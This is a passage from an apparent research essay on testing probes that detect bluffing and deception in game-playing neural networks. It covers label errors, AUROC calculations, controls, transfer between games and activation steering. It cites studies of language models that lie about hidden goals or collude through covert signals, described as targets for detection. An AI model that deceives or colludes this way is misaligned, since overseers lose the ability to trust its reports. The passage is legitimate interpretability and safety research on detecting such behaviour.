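Menon and colleagues point out that when label errors are random, the ranking with the highest AUROC on the corrupted labels also has the highest AUROC on the clean ones, although finding it takes more data. Charoenphakdee and colleagues add that this guarantee can fail when training optimises a substitute for AUROC, such as the logistic objective, so a simple probe may still end up somewhat worse.

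Systematic labelling errors are more harmful than random ones because the probe learns them. Suppose that 1,000 decisions consist of 100 bluffs with weak hands, 100 slow-plays with strong hands and 800 ordinary moves. A labelling rule that checks only raises marks every slow-play as honest, so 10% of its labels are wrong. The table compares these errors with random label flips at the same rate. It assumes that the activations allow a perfect probe in each case and that the probe trained on the faulty rule's labels treats slow-plays as ordinary moves.

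| Errors in the labels | AUROC against the labels | AUROC against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% flipped at random | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Every slow-play marked honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A mediocre probe that has learned the faulty rule looks perfect when scored against that rule's labels, whereas random label errors would lower even a perfect probe's score. Testing on held-out examples doesn't reveal the problem, because the same rule labels those too. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the theory to error rates that vary with the input. It assumes that, for any input, the probabilities of flipping a positive label and flipping a negative one add up to less than 1. A rule that mislabels every slow-play violates that assumption. The practical remedy is to test the probe on some decisions labelled by another method, such as an exact calculation of beliefs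 in a smaller version of the game.

### Moves that separate deception from weakness

A better-designed set of examples can stop a probe from relying on the card-and-action shortcut. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to language models in a dataset of 163,016 conversations. In much of the dataset, the model gives an honest or deceptive answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the model replies honestly or deceptively. Replying "yes" is honest if the first answer was honest and a lie if it was deceptive. The dataset includes all four combinations of answer and reply, so a probe can't tell whether a reply is a lie from the reply alone or the first answer alone.

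The one-bet game can't provide this, because player 1 never has a deceptive move with an ace. Kuhn's three-card game can. Each player gets a jack, queen or king, and in one of the game's equilibria player 1 bets a sixth of its jacks and half of its kings. When player 2 holds the queen, player 1 is equally likely to hold either of the others, and Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

| Player 1's card and action | Probability of that card before | Probability after | Misleading? |
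|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, bet | 0.50 | 0.25 | Yes |
| King, check | 0.50 | 0.375 | Yes |
| King, bet | 0.50 | 0.75 | No |
| Jack, check | 0.50 | 0.625 | No |

Suppose a linear probe adds a to its score for a king and b for a bet. The two misleading moves score a and b, and the two honest moves score a + b and 0. b is greater than 0 exactly when a is less than a + b, and a is greater than 0 exactly when b is less than a + b. The misleading move therefore scores higher in exactly half of the four comparisons (counting ties as half), whatever the weights. On a test set with equal numbers of all four moves, the probe's AUROC is 1/2.

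A linear probe that does well on this test must be using something in the network that already combines the card and the action. This is much better evidence than a perfect score in the one-bet game, but it isn't conclusive. A neural network mixes its inputs in many ways, so even one with random weights may contain the right combination by chance. The researcher should therefore run the same test on an untrained network of the same shape. The probe also has to be linear, since a nonlinear probe could combine the card and the action itself.

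Shuffling the labels is a weaker control but still worth running. The researcher randomly reassigns the existing labels among the examples, trains a new probe, and tests it on held-out examples whose labels have also been shuffled. The probe should score about 0.5. A higher score suggests a leak between training and test data, for instance because both contain positions from the same game that share one label. This control does not detect shortcuts, because a probe that relies on the card and the action would pass it.

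### The same move against an opponent who knows

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probe on two language models that both denied having a certain kind of hidden goal. The denial was true of one model and false of the other. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, so the transcripts had the same structure. Their probe, trained on other conversations, separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

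A game version would keep the queen and the bet but change what player 2 knows. If player 2 has already seen the card, the bet can't mislead. The agent needs to be told that player 2 has seen it, or its activations will be the same in both cases. But an agent that knew this before betting would check instead. The researcher could avoid this problem by telling the agent just after it bets, in a longer game where the information matters to a later decision.

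Bluffing would remain worthwhile only if few enough opponents had seen the card. In the one-bet game, if one opponent in ten has seen it, a bet with a queen breaks even when the others call about 44% of the time.

The researcher would train the probe only on hands where player 2 has not seen the card, then test it both on new hands of that kind and on hands where player 2 has seen the card. If bets with a queen score the same in both, the probe is probably detecting the card and the action. If the score falls when player 2 has seen the card, the probe depends on something connected with player 2's knowledge. Telling the agent that player 2 has seen the card might itself disturb the activations, so the researcher would also check that the score for bets with an ace doesn't fall in the same way.

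### A second game

A probe trained on a poker network can't be moved to a separate Stratego network, because the activations of the two networks mean different things. Testing whether a probe transfers requires one network that plays both games, or several versions of one game. Two versions of the one-bet game would be especially useful. In one, the lowest card wins, so the ace becomes the bluffing card. The other uses the deck with three aces to every queen, where player 1 bets every hand and the bet leaves player 2's belief unchanged. The table shows the score different probes should give each bet.

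| What the probe reads | Queen's bet, usual game | Ace's bet, lowest card wins | Queen's bet, three aces to every queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen and bet | High | Low | High |
| Losing card and bet | High | High | High |
| Fall in player 2's belief in the truth | High | High | Low |

Reversing the ranks therefore exposes a probe that has learned a particular card, but exposing one that has learned "weak hand and bet" requires changing the deck.

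Results from language models suggest that transfer is possible but depends heavily on the training data. In *The Point of No Return*, predictors trained on four settings and tested on a fifth did poorly when they relied on the model's words, and better when they used changes in its attention patterns. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traced probes' failures on new writing styles to narrow training data. Adding more styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98. A bluff probe that fails in a second game might likewise need training on more varied games, so failure alone wouldn't prove that the network lacks a common representation of bluffing.

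Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on language models told to collude in committee discussions, then tested the probes on blackjack games in which colluding players passed on card counts through public signals. The best detector for each of four models had an AUROC of at least 0.99. The detectors transferred only partially to collusion that had emerged without instructions. By analogy, a probe trained on an agent that earns a bonus for misleading others might miss many bluffs by an agent trained only to win.

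Bluffs, concealment and feints may also need separate probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best single probe for all kinds of deception in language models improved AUROC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because the probes were chosen after the results were known, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

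### Changing the activations

None of these tests shows that the network uses what the probe finds. To test that, a researcher can change the activations and watch the play. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) does this by shifting the activations along the probe's own weights until the probe's output reaches a chosen value. If g is the list of activations, w the probe's weights and t the value wanted for w·g, the smallest change that works is

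g′ = g + [(t − w·g) / (w·w)] w.

Bush and colleagues intervened on their Sokoban network and made it form and carry out plans that the researchers had chosen. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports weaker results for language models. Pushing the activations towards a belief about the opponent's strategy moved play in the expected direction in around 70% of matrix games. In poker, pushing one model towards the belief that its opponent held a stronger card worked only about half the time, no better than chance.

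When a researcher lowers a bluff probe's output, the pattern of changes matters as much as their size. The table shows what should happen in the one-bet game.

| What the probed direction carries | Bets with a queen | Bets with an ace |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a queen | More often | No change |
| Being about to bet | Less often | Less often |
| Expecting player 2 to be misled | Less often | No less often |

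The last two rows are easy to confuse. At equilibrium the agent bets a queen half the time and an ace almost always, so the same push changes the betting rate much more for a queen. A push that lowers the log-odds of betting by 1 in both cases takes the queen from 50% to 27%, but takes an ace that the network bets 99.9% of the time only to 99.7%. The push would seem to have affected only the bluffs. The researcher should therefore compare changes in log-odds, and should also try random pushes of the same size, since almost any disturbance might change how often the agent bets a queen.

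Even the right pattern wouldn't show what the direction represents, because a direction that represented only "bet this weak hand" would produce the same changes as one that represented an expectation about player 2.

### When there may be nothing to find

Smith and colleagues explain why it is hard to know whether a deception detector works. Game-playing agents avoid some of these difficulties. A language model may treat a scenario as fiction and play a part in it, or its prompt may change what it believes, whereas a poker network does not role-play. Smith and colleagues also describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two helps to infer the third. A language model's desires are often as uncertain as its beliefs, but a poker agent's are easier to identify because the researcher who trained it knows exactly what it was rewarded for.

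Labels based on an action's effects cover both reflexive and tactical deception, so a probe can score well overall while failing completely on one of them. If 90% of an agent's bluffs are reflexive, a probe that detects the reflexive ones perfectly and ranks the tactical ones at random has an AUROC of 0.9 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95. To find the failure, a researcher would need to separate the two kinds by testing what the agent was aiming at, then score the probe on each.

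A network might also deceive without containing any general representation of deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. The program could find each attack separately through search, without any internal "discovered attack" feature. Bluffing could work the same way. In the one-bet game, player 1's equilibrium policy is to bet an ace with probability 1 and a queen with probability 1/2. A network that stored only those two numbers would bluff perfectly, and a probe could find only the card and the probability of betting it.
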